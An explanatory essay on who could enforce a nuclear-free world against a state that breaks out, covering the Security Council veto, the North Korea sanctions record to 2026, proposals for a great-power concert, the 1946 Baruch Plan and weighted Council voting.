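# Who would enforce a nuclear-free world against a state that breaks out

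## What is the enforcement gap in a nuclear-free world?

A nuclear-free world is one in which every state has dismantled its nuclear weapons and promised not to build new ones. Nine states have such weapons today: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If all nine gave them up, the knowledge of how to make a bomb would remain, and so would many of the civilian plants that can produce the material for its core. A state might then break its promise and start building nuclear weapons, secretly or openly, which arms-control specialists call breakout. The enforcement gap is the lack of a trusted way to decide how to respond to a detected violation and to carry out that response.

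### The rules that exist now

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognizes five states as legitimate holders for the time being: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. In return, they undertook to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, broke the rules and left. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2009) therefore excludes it from a count of eight nuclear-armed states, which covers only those that acquired the weapons without violating a treaty.

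If a state leaves the NPT and builds nuclear weapons, five other members already have nuclear weapons to balance it. A universal ban would remove that counterweight, as Perkovich and Acton point out, and something else would have to replace it.

International law limits the use of force against a state that breaks out. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (Koplow 2016), a law article on enforcing disarmament, finds only two exceptions. The first is self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but the classic test, from a nineteenth-century dispute over a ship named the *Caroline*, requires a danger so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. A government still enriching uranium, months away from a bomb, would hardly meet that test. The second exception is force authorised by the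 UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets the Council declare a threat to the peace and order sanctions or military action.

The Council has fifteen members. The five permanent members, the P5, are the same states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Any one of them can veto a substantive decision, and could use the veto to shield itself or a friend from punishment. Koplow thinks that any realistic treaty abolishing nuclear weapons must include, as a last resort, military strikes on the cheater's weapons and plants, so it matters a good deal who can lawfully order them.

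### Iklé's question

Governments can miss a violation, or they can detect it and fail to respond effectively. For a long time, most of the arms control debate focused on the danger of missing violations. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected to this emphasis in January 1961, when the great powers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. "Detecting violations is not enough," wrote Iklé (1961) in *After Detection—What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a state tempted to cheat will consider what happens after inspectors catch it. If it expects to discourage, avoid or withstand the reaction, even a very good inspection system will not deter it.

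Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, sorts the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: the response of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military steps that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and steps that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé thought world opinion was powerless because "memory is so short". He also expected sanctions to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and to fade because the injured state would usually have other long-term policies that it did not want to put at risk.

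Restorative military measures alone were a weak deterrent, because a state that risks only a return to its starting position has little to lose by cheating. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted the injured states to threaten more than restoration, chiefly through higher military spending and renewed competition, and to show beforehand that they would bear the cost.

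Deterring a violator depends heavily on how likely others are to act when they detect an illegal weapons programme. Let *G* be what the violator gains from a weapon that nobody takes away, *p* the probability that others detect the programme in time, *r* the probability that they then act, and *C* the penalty they impose beyond removing the weapon. The violator's expected result is (1 − *pr*)*G* − *prC*. If others only remove the weapon, *C* is zero and the expected result is never negative, however good the inspectors are. Suppose detection is 95 per cent likely. If action is certain to follow, a penalty of a little over a twentieth of *G* is enough to deter. If the chance of action is 50 per cent, the penalty has to exceed *G* by about a tenth. Perfect inspection would hardly help, because with *p* at 1 and *r* at one half the penalty must still be as large as *G*.

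The historical record suggests that detection has been stronger than enforcement. With the possible exception of the wartime Manhattan Project in the United States, Perkovich and Acton knew of no state that had run a significant secret plant for making bomb material without arousing the strong suspicion of a state with advanced intelligence services. Their five cases were Israel in the 1960s, Pakistan and then North Korea over the next three decades, and later Iran and Syria. The list somewhat overstates how reliable detection has been, because it cannot include a plant that nobody ever suspected. Three of the five states still went on to build weapons, although two of them, Israel and Pakistan, had never signed the NPT and so had not breached it.

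*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2018) looks for an answer to Iklé's question in history, comparing German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Among other things, it asks whether the violator and the enforcers in each case had unequal stakes and resolve. The same question arises for a nuclear-free world, where a breakout may alarm some states much more than others.

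### Punishing, and deciding to punish

Nearly half a century after Iklé, the nuclear-policy analysts George Perkovich and James Acton took up the problem for the extreme case in which no state has any nuclear weapons left. They first published their study in September 2008 as an Adelphi Paper from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, hoping to provoke a debate that governments were not having. They noted that no nuclear-weapon state employed even one person full time to work out how it could verifiably dismantle its whole arsenal.

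In 2009 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, reprinted the paper with seventeen replies by officials, former officials and analysts from thirteen countries. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, wrote on international institutions, and Harald Müller on the need for great powers to act in concert. Lawrence Freedman, Scott Sagan, Patricia Lewis, Pan Zhenqiang and V. R. Raghavan also replied, as did Brad Roberts, who had gone back to Iklé's article. In the closing essay, Perkovich and Acton used the criticisms to clarify the main disagreements rather than defend the paper point by point.

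Perkovich and Acton's chapter on enforcement divides the task in two. States need punishments that deter a would-be violator and deny it the benefits of cheating. They also need a procedure for triggering those punishments, one that other states accept as legitimate and that works fast enough to remove the threat. Perkovich and Acton thought that everybody recognised the need for punishments, but that most writers on disarmament had underestimated the need for a procedure because they tacitly assumed somebody would apply the agreed penalties once a violation came to light.

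Analysts broadly agree on a series of escalating penalties, from a demand for an explanation through suspended nuclear cooperation, economic sanctions and a halt to arms sales, up to military action and, in the extreme, the removal of a government. Existing treaties rely on much the same measures, but a nuclear ban would need them to be more certain.

Enforcers might also need to be quick. In the worst case that Perkovich and Acton describe, a state designs its weapon, makes all the non-nuclear parts and masters shaping the core before it diverts any nuclear material. Going from diversion to a finished bomb might then take days or even hours. China made its first core in one day. A committee that needs weeks to agree on a resolution would act too late, so enforcers would have to act on the earlier preparations, which look much less like a bomb.

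Earlier blueprints for abolition offered little help with this. In November 1995 the Australian prime minister, Paul Keating, announced the Canberra Commission, a panel of seventeen experts who were to propose practical steps towards a nuclear-free world. Their report of August 1996 included about three pages and an annex on verification. The commissioners accepted that inspectors might miss an attempted breakout but judged a nuclear-free world safer all the same. Perkovich and Acton found only one sentence on the nature of enforcement in the report's 120 pages, a recommendation that the Security Council "continue its consideration of how it might address" violations that come to its attention. In the sentences around it, the commissioners observe that states must be confident of action and express the hope that the UN system will work. They do not specify there who would act, on what evidence,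 or how soon. Governments have implemented none of the commission's recommendations, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Thirty years on* (2026).

Campaigners for a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty banning the weapons outright, went somewhat further. They included short sections on enforcement and breakout in *Security and Survival* (International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1999) and returned to the subject in *Securing our Survival* (International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms, 2007). They concluded that the ban's stability may depend on whether the major powers see it as serving their security, and on a norm against the weapons that would grow stronger as the regime endured. Perkovich and Acton thought this was correct but not enough to persuade states that now rely on nuclear deterrence to sign. Their doubt seems fair, because a norm that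 strengthens with age would be weakest in the first years after the last warhead is gone, when governments would be most nervous.

### Why most violations would be open to argument

Perkovich and Acton thought the most likely form of breakout would be activity that might or might not be part of a weapons programme, like the activity the Security Council had been arguing over with Iran. A medium-sized power might also build a few weapons to keep a larger one from intervening on its territory. They thought both cases more likely than the one the word "breakout" suggests, in which a ruler unveils a secret arsenal and starts making threats.

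Good inspection makes such cases more common because it finds a programme before it has produced a weapon. The accused government can then say that it never meant to build one, that the work was peaceful, and that it left the activity out of its declarations by mistake. Or it could admit that it had started to build one, but say it only wanted to warn off a threatening neighbour and get the world's attention.

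In the paper's first example, inspectors find a state secretly making polonium-210, a radioactive metal that can be used in a bomb's initiator, the component that sets off the chain reaction. But they find no programme to acquire fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Or suppose they find an undeclared enrichment plant but no evidence that it has yet made highly enriched uranium. Would other governments agree on swift punishment in either case?

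Governments could disagree about enforcement for many reasons. Bruce Larkin, who compiled an encyclopedia of disarmament questions, listed several, and Perkovich and Acton adapted his list and added one. If a state had an enrichment plant, governments might disagree about whether it amounted to breakout, or whether its owners intended it to. Even if they agreed that it did, they might dispute whether the offence was serious enough to call for enforcement, or how urgent enforcement was, given different estimates of how long a bomb would take. Some might doubt that any available measure would work. Others might value their trade or alliance with the accused state above enforcement. Some might suspect the governments pressing for action of wanting to enlarge their own power. Better inspectors could narrow the disputes about facts and timing, but the others concern interests and trust, which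 inspectors can't measure.

Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states took little interest in doing the same with Iraq, because the cheating did not endanger them. Roberts also cites the Reagan administration's accusation that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons, the so-called Yellow Rain, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The accusation persuaded few allies, and many stopped trusting American evidence as a result. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punitive measures.

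The IAEA may be unable to prove that a hidden plant exists unless it can visit the site, and a state with something to hide would probably refuse access. Perkovich and Acton thought, based on recent experience, that the Security Council might then decline to back the inspectors without stronger evidence, which only a visit could supply. They propose that governments act on the balance of probabilities rather than wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt. That would speed up enforcement but sometimes punish innocent states.

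Governments could also reduce disputes over what counts as a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal Plan, an American proposal from 1946, called for international ownership of the most dangerous nuclear activities. If no state may run its own enrichment plant, any such plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. International ownership would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would not solve the problem of finding secret plants. In 2008, almost every state and company that made fissile material firmly resisted the idea.

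### Who would feel threatened

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, the same small illegal arsenal would threaten some states more than others. Israel is so small that a few warheads in the hands of a hostile neighbour could destroy it. Perkovich and Acton did not expect Israel to give up its last nuclear weapons unless the threat from its neighbours had shrunk greatly, enforcement worked, and intelligence would give it enough warning to win a race to rearm.

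The United States is at the other end of the scale. It is large, it could probably rebuild a nuclear arsenal without much difficulty, and its conventional forces could do intolerable damage to any government that attacked it. A breakout would almost certainly not threaten its existence. But other powers might agree to abolition only if the United States first cut back the conventional forces that make it so secure and that could also stop a violator. American leaders and voters also would not calmly separate a threat to the nation from a threat to "only" one or two cities.

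Britain lies between them. It is a small country, with a large share of its people and its political and financial centre in London. A few modest-sized bombs could stop London from functioning as the capital. Yet Britain, like France, lacked the long-range conventional forces to be confident of pre-empting or deterring an attack by a distant enemy with a handful of illegal missiles.

Each government would face a different risk from breakout and would weigh it against the risk of keeping a small arsenal and seeing deterrence fail. Perkovich and Acton concluded that none of the eight states they counted would dismantle its last weapon unless it trusted enforcement to work in the circumstances it feared most. Enforcement fast enough for Washington might be too slow to help Israel. They thought treaty language alone would not create that trust. Governments would judge by how the five permanent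 members of the Security Council handled violations during disarmament, and if the five could not cooperate on those, disarmament would stop.

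## Can the Security Council do it while five states hold a veto?

Perkovich and Acton found it hard to picture any enforcer other than the Security Council, mainly because of the P5's bargaining power rather than the Council's effectiveness. The P5 own five of the eight arsenals that Perkovich and Acton counted, and each would accept a ban only on terms that suited it. If even one of the five wanted to keep enforcement in the Council, where it has a veto, nobody could make it accept a different enforcer.

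The five might give up their vetoes along with their weapons. Perkovich and Acton did not rule this out, but judging from past experience, they thought it more likely that at least one would refuse.

If the Council gets the job and the veto stays, a permanent member can still shield itself or a friend. Perkovich and Acton imagine that inspectors catch Israel secretly making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, during a crisis with an Egyptian government led by the Muslim Brotherhood. Israel says the centrifuges are for a peaceful plant. The United States might well disagree with Russia, France or China about how to respond. China and the United States might also disagree if the doubts were about Japan's nuclear work.

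Governments have protected allies without a veto. The IAEA discovered that South Korea had carried out undeclared experiments in enrichment and in reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States lobbied other members of the agency's board not to find its ally in non-compliance.

Members can also delay the Council before it votes. Governments learned of Iran's secret enrichment programme in August 2002, but the Council did not pass its first sanctions resolution until December 2006, almost four and a half years later. During that time, Russia, China and others insisted that the IAEA prove what Iran intended. By July 2008 Iran had still not complied with that resolution or the two that followed. By comparison, the IAEA assumes that a state needs about a month to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium into a weapon.

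They did expect the Council to move faster in a world that had banned nuclear weapons, at least if inspectors caught a state diverting nuclear material. The American writer Jonathan Schell went further in his reply to them, finding it unimaginable that a Russia and a China planning to do without nuclear weapons would let Iran develop them. Russia and China would certainly have more to lose from a breakout than they do now, but a government can care a great deal about proliferation and still put something else first. In a 2004 election debate, President George W. Bush called the spread of nuclear weapons the greatest threat to the United States. The next year his government agreed to nuclear cooperation with India, which had built its weapons outside the NPT, because it valued the partnership more than it feared the damage to the treaty.

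### What India, Pakistan and Israel would want

The P5 can dictate terms because they can refuse to give up their weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel can refuse too. An enforcer acceptable to the P5 but not to those three states would leave three arsenals in place.

India has long campaigned for a permanent seat on the Council. Perkovich and Acton thought that in negotiations on a ban it would ask for a veto too, because its main rival, China, has one. China could block enforcement if it or a friend broke the ban, while India, if accused, would have to rely on another state's veto. No Indian party could easily defend giving up the country's nuclear weapons on those terms. Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst who also replied to the paper, added that India had built the bomb partly as a shortcut to great-power status. He thought serious reform of the Council might therefore have to come before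 disarmament, so that other regional powers would see less reason to do the same.

But if India received a veto in exchange for giving up its warheads, other governments might conclude that it had earned the veto by building them. In *A Realistic Approach to Nuclear Disarmament*, Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat writing in a personal capacity, suggested sending the opposite signal by opening permanent membership to states without nuclear weapons.

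Pakistan would probably oppose a permanent seat for India. It might demand one too, though most governments would not regard it as a serious candidate, or it might rally other states against India and put the disarmament process at risk. Pakistan would have a strong case, since it would be giving up weapons it keeps largely because of India, while India gained the power to stop the Council from acting on an Indian breakout.

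Israel would probably not ask for a seat, because it knows most states would reject the idea. Perkovich and Acton expected it to insist instead that the Council first show it could enforce resolutions affecting Israel's security.

India may not even want to help enforce a ban. V. R. Raghavan, a retired Indian general, doubted that India would see joining a coalition of enforcers as in its interests, and he wanted enforcement powers to be subject to the will of all UN members. Perkovich and Acton replied by asking how India could hold a permanent seat on a Council responsible for the ban and not take part. One possible answer is that a veto is useful to a state that only wants to stop others from acting.

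Each additional veto creates another state that the Council cannot punish and that can protect its friends. Perkovich and Acton worried that negotiators who took on disarmament and Council reform together might fail at both. Ernesto Zedillo thought that abolition would reach a dead end unless governments reformed the veto itself.

### North Korea, 2006 to 2026

The Council's dealings with North Korea are the closest precedent for how it would handle a breakout. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested nuclear weapons in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016 and again in 2017, according to the UN count in Asharq Al-Awsat's *After Veto, Russia Says Big Powers Need to Stop ‘Strangling’ North Korea*.

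The permanent members cooperated on sanctions against North Korea for more than a decade. In 2006 the Council passed Resolution 1718, which imposed targeted sanctions, including an arms embargo, and created the 1718 Committee to oversee them. The Council passed further resolutions up to 2017, and neither China nor Russia vetoed any of them. From 12 June 2009 a Panel of Experts gathered evidence of violations and reported twice a year (minutes of a UN Security Council meeting, 2025).

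The Council's sanctions on North Korea became very broad. In 2017 it barred UN members from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave members until 2019 to send home those already doing so, in order to cut off wages that the North Korean government was taking to pay for its weapons. North Korea still kept its weapons, and carried out five of its six nuclear tests after the first sanctions resolution.

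In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate. The panel stopped work on 30 April, though the sanctions on North Korea stayed in force. Russia called the experts biased and a tool of the West, and accused the United States and its allies of caring only about "strangling" North Korea.

Russia could end the monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea but not the sanctions themselves, because the monitoring panel's mandate had an end date and the sanctions do not. Russia could veto the resolution renewing the panel, but lifting the sanctions takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. In September 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, called for a review of the sanctions, as Infox.ru's *МИД России призвал пересмотреть санкции Совбеза ООН против КНДР* (2026) reported. The same month Russia and China vetoed the renewal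 of a similar panel on Iran, although eleven of the fifteen members voted for it and two abstained, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

Eleven governments, among them the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, replaced the North Korea panel in October 2024 with their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). It can investigate and publish, but it doesn't work for the Council. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad, in at least 17 countries, seven years after the deadline for sending them home. They earned their government an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

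Most North Korean workers abroad are in two countries with a veto. The MSMT puts 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some of them make military drones. It says that the Russian government invented a student visa scheme to disguise them. The ranges are wide, and the figures come from governments that have been hostile to North Korea for decades and that rely partly on unpublished information. But even the lowest total, 35,000, is large for a practice that the Council banned outright. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reported that a human rights group in Seoul and the British research group Data Desk alleged in June 2026 that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had recovered, through a shipping network that runs by way of China and Russia.

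The Council's North Korea sanctions committee still does routine work. It amended one entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But that August it had no chair, because the Council's members had not agreed on who should lead its committees that year, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Disputes over other countries had held up the agreement. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, traced much of the delay to the quarrel over Iran. The United States had also objected to Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti, apparently because of tensions between the two presidents, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

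In April 2026 the UN's political affairs chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council that North Korea had launched a new five-year military plan in violation of the Council's resolutions (UN News, *Continued militarisation a ‘serious concern’, political affairs chief warns Security Council*, 2026). The United States, Australia and the European Union added their own sanctions that autumn. At the end of October, North Korea's foreign ministry replied that sanctions would "never work" and would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state (Yonhap, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

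This evidence does not apply directly to a nuclear-free world. The P5 kept their own arsenals, so a North Korean bomb was much less dangerous to them than it would be if they had none. The Council also began its sanctions only after North Korea had tested a weapon, and stopping a state before it finishes a weapon may be easier than making it give one up.

The North Korean case does apply to a nuclear-free world in one respect, which is how long enforcement has to last. China and Russia agreed to the toughest sanctions in 2017. Seven years later Russia used its veto to end the monitoring, and both countries now host North Korean workers whom the sanctions were meant to send home. Iklé had expected sanctions to fade, and a ruler planning a breakout could reasonably expect the same. Even if no permanent member protected him when inspectors caught him, he could wait until one did.

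### Müller's great-power concert

Harald Müller, who directed a peace research institute in Frankfurt, thought that Perkovich and Acton had paid too little attention to relations among the great powers. He replied that any move towards abolition requires the nuclear-armed states to have real and growing confidence that none of them intends harm to the others. He argued that they must also be able to stay united against a state that breaks the rules, even if that requires joint military action.

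Neither is possible, he argues, if the great powers are competing seriously for primacy. Rivals look for allies, and a state that wants the bomb can be a useful one. If one power tried to force such a state to comply, the others would see it as a grab for influence and defend the rule-breaker. He thought the risk was especially high because power was shifting from the Atlantic world to Asia.

Müller's model for avoiding this is the Concert of Europe, the system of conferences and consultations through which the great powers kept peace among themselves for more than a generation after the Napoleonic Wars. He draws seven rules from it:

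- The members treat one another as equals.
- They give up military strategies that depend on superiority or on overwhelming offensive power.
- They respect one another's vital interests, which include a secure region around each of them.
- They consult all the time on matters that concern them all.
- They do not use force unilaterally.
- They step up consultation as soon as a crisis threatens.
- They do not try to gain an advantage over one another in a crisis.

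He also adds a condition that the original concert lacked. The great powers must leave smaller states alone if they obey international law, because otherwise those states would have a reason to want nuclear weapons.

The old concert worked even though its members ranged from fairly liberal Britain to autocratic Russia. Müller credits its success to restraint in crises and to its members' understanding of one another's interests. He did not think the Security Council could play this role any time soon, because governments would find it so hard to update its membership. He proposed instead adding at least China and India to the G8, the group of large industrial states that then included Russia. In 2009 he already thought the Bush administration had largely destroyed the basis for a concert, and he cited the war between Russia and Georgia as further proof that one was far off. The other G8 members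 shut Russia out in 2014 after it annexed Crimea.

His second argument is that each stage of disarmament would change the politics in which governments take the next one. He pictures three stages, first restoring arms control and widening it to all the nuclear-armed states, then cutting each arsenal to around a hundred weapons or fewer, and finally going to zero. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time, in a politically binding way, to admit foreign observers to its military manoeuvres. Experts recognised this as a momentous change, but none predicted that the process would end in German unification a few years later. Similarly, an enforcement problem that looks insoluble now might have disappeared by the time arsenals are down to a hundred weapons. Müller therefore didn't want anyone to fix the details now, and proposed a standing group on compliance and enforcement that would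 keep revising its plans as conditions changed.

### What a century of collective security suggests

Brad Roberts read the same history and was much less hopeful. Governments have been trying for about a century to build collective security, a system in which all states act together against an aggressor. In his reply to Perkovich and Acton, he argues that most failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons happened because the major powers' interests diverged or because those powers were ineffective protectors of countries that then sought their own deterrent. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush had hoped for a "New World Order" in which states would enforce global norms together. By 2009, as Roberts saw it, the Council had failed to prevent or reverse proliferation by India, Pakistan and North Korea, had done little to curb Iran, and had split publicly over Iraq. It is unclear from this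 record why a new push for disarmament would do better.

Roberts still thought the effort worthwhile, because a world in which the major powers acted together would be better even if it never gave up nuclear weapons. He also thought the nuclear-weapon states could justify their unequal rights in the meantime only by carrying out their responsibilities better. He worried that Perkovich and Acton had said little about facing a state that brandished its illegal bombs.

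Müller can answer that the failures Roberts cites all happened among rivals armed with nuclear weapons, so they tell us little about powers that have spent a generation disarming together. This is fair, but path-dependence can also work against disarmament. On Müller's account, cooperation on North Korea should have made further cooperation easier. It lasted from 2006 to 2017 and then collapsed, for reasons that had a lot to do with what Russia and China wanted elsewhere. Müller's argument shows that past failures don't rule out a concert, but it gives governments no particular reason to expect one.

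Zaluar raises a different objection to Perkovich and Acton, which also applies to Müller. Perkovich and Acton wanted governments to settle the disputes over Taiwan, Kashmir, Palestine and perhaps Russia's borderlands before taking the last step to zero. Zaluar thought this would take several decades even on the most optimistic assumptions, and that new disputes would have arisen by then, so the preconditions would keep changing. He also thought that major powers' interests would keep shifting with changes in energy, food, climate and technology, so no reconciliation would be final. He argued that peace in a world without nuclear weapons would depend on rules and institutions strong and legitimate enough for major states to settle their quarrels through them. A strong Security Council would be one of those institutions, although it would have to change to fit a distribution of power very different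 from that of 1945.

Zaluar preferred not to pursue the question of what the Council should do about an actual breakout. He called it "the political equivalent of an elephant cemetery", a place where great debates go to die. He argued that governments should first cut their arsenals to a few hundred weapons in total and make them less prominent in world politics, which would take at least a decade, and return to the question later. That is sensible advice for a government with thousands of warheads, but it is of no use to one deciding whether to dismantle its last ten, which is the decision Perkovich and Acton were writing about.

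### Would a concert solve the enforcement problem?

The present Security Council could enforce a ban if the great powers reliably agreed about rule-breakers, because nobody would use the veto. The enforcement gap exists because they do not reliably agree. Müller has described such agreement as the condition for closing the gap, and Perkovich and Acton had earlier made much the same point when they wrote that enforcement would depend on relations among the major powers.

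The concert does add a set of rules, which they lacked, that governments could start following now and that others could watch them keep or break. But one rule would make enforcement harder, because it requires each member to respect the others' vital interests, including a secure region around each of them. North Korea borders both China and Russia. If China said that the collapse of the North Korean government would threaten Chinese security, the other members would have to choose between respecting that interest and enforcing the ban. The same choice would keep coming up, because the states most likely to break out are often neighbours or clients of a great power.

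Müller's rule also requires members to give up the unilateral use of force. Perkovich and Acton expected that if the authorised body could not decide, the most powerful states might act alone or in small coalitions, and they saw this as one of the main worries in any negotiation about a ban. The rule is meant to remove that worry, but it would also give every great power in the concert a veto in practice, including those that have none today. A member that could not persuade the others to act against a hostile neighbour building a bomb would not be allowed to use force alone.

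## Could enforcement be given to a body without a veto?

If great powers cannot agree on how to treat a state that breaks the rules, they could agree in advance to accept being outvoted. They could remove the Security Council veto on this one subject or set up a new body without a veto. The United States proposed a version of this in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

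In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy out of weapons. President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to represent the United States. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech that opened the talks on 14 June, Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities worldwide and license and inspect the rest. Once this system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

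Baruch wanted the treaty itself to set penalties for illegal possession of a bomb or bomb material, seizure of the Authority's plants, wilful interference with its work, and dangerous projects run without its licence. The Charter allowed punishment only if all five permanent members agreed, so Baruch asked for an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted the exception because enforcement had to be quick. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

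*The Baruch Plan*, a history written for the US Congress (Wu 1972), explains that the Council would still have decided how to respond to a violation, but without a veto. Baruch added this himself. The Acheson–Lilienthal Plan, on which he built, left out punishment. It was meant as an alarm that would give other countries about a year to go to war with conventional weapons. The officials and scientists who produced it unanimously opposed adding sanctions, which they considered unworkable in the politics of the time, but Truman sided with Baruch.

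The American position had changed quickly. During the Charter negotiations, the United States had strongly supported the veto because it would not let an international body send American troops into action without its consent. Wu suggests that the bomb's destructive power explains much of the change, along with a growing belief that any violator would probably be the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

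Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days after Baruch's speech. He wanted a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required all existing bombs, which only the United States had, to be destroyed within three months. A system of control and sanctions would come afterwards. He rejected any weakening of the rule that the permanent members must be unanimous, and in July he called such a change "wrong, and perhaps fatal". American diplomats replied that the rule would remain intact, because states would enter the arrangement freely and the exception would cover only atomic energy.

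Ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the commission submitted it to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. The report called for a treaty that would ban any veto protecting a wilful violator, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Mexico had proposed an amendment to bar governments from using a veto to obstruct inspections as well (United Nations, 1946).

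None of this changed the Soviet position. In May 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) declared an impasse. On 22 June the Council voted nine to two for an American resolution approving the commission's work, but a State Department note records that the Soviet vote against it counted as a veto. The General Assembly backed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but its vote was not binding. The talks ended in November 1949, soon after the Soviet Union had exploded its own atomic bomb.

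Besides the veto, the two sides disagreed about inspection and about when the United States would give up its monopoly, so the veto may not have been the only reason the plan failed. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the Authority take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain by not asking which cases those were. But according to the introduction to Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they did not, changing the voting rule would not have won them over.

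The vote counts explain why the Soviet Union cared so much about the veto. It lost by wide margins in the commission, the Council and the Assembly. A government that expects to lose every vote has good reason to keep a veto, whether or not it plans to cheat. Any replacement for the veto has to be acceptable to the governments that expect to be in the minority, and in 1946 the Americans offered the Soviet Union no such replacement.

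### Weighted votes

In *The Role of International Institutions in the Disarmament Process*, his reply to Perkovich and Acton, Zedillo proposed reassuring powerful states by giving them more votes. Governments had tried for years to enlarge the Security Council, most recently in 2005, and he thought it was fortunate that they had failed. A larger Council would find it harder to agree, and enlarging it would make deeper reform harder later. Bargaining theory also implies that a member with a veto has a great deal of power, while one without has almost none.

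Zedillo would first restrict the veto and eventually abolish it. Each Council member's number of votes would then depend on variables such as its GDP and military capacity. The most important decisions, including those on enforcing disarmament, would need a supermajority. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), Perkovich and Acton agreed with him that the Council's effectiveness would depend more on its decision-making rules than on its size.

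He gave no formula or threshold. As an illustration, the table sets each state's weight at the average of its share of world output and its share of world military spending, with spending as a crude stand-in for military capacity. It uses approximate 2024 shares, with output at market exchange rates, and the Council's 2026 membership. The last column converts the weights into shares of the Council's votes.

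| Council member | World output (%) | World military spending (%) | Weight (%) | Share of Council votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 37 | 31.5 | 55 |
| China | 17 | 12 | 14.5 | 25 |
| Russia | 2 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 3.3 | 3 | 3.2 | 6 |
| France | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Ten elected members together | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |

The United States would have more than half the votes, so it could block any decision by itself, whether the threshold was two-thirds or three-quarters.

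Whether China could block a decision would depend on the threshold. Blocking a motion that needs two-thirds takes more than a third of the votes. China has about a quarter, and China and Russia together have about 32 per cent, so they would need the support of Britain, France or a good number of the elected members. If the threshold were three-quarters, China would be on the edge of being able to block decisions alone, and could easily do so with Russia. These results are sensitive to small changes. An increase in Russia's military budget could bring the two countries' combined share to a third. If the formula measured output by purchasing power instead of market exchange rates, China would have nearly 30 per cent of the votes and the United States about half.

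A two-thirds vote could therefore authorise force against Russia, and just possibly against China, if the United States, Britain, France and a few elected members supported it. It could never authorise force against the United States. Zedillo wanted to eliminate the veto, but this formula would in effect leave the United States with one. China and Russia would have little reason to accept that, and Britain and France would each exchange a veto for about a twentieth of the votes. All five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter, so any one of them could block the change.

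Even if India, Japan, Germany and Brazil joined the Council, the United States would still have about 46 per cent of the votes, enough to block a two-thirds decision. India would have about 5 per cent and China about 21. That is unlikely to satisfy India, which would probably want the same protection as China.

If every state voted, the American share of the weighted vote would fall to 31.5 per cent. The United States could still block a three-quarters decision alone, but it would need one large ally, such as Germany, to block a two-thirds decision. China could not block a decision under either rule, even with the support of Russia and India.

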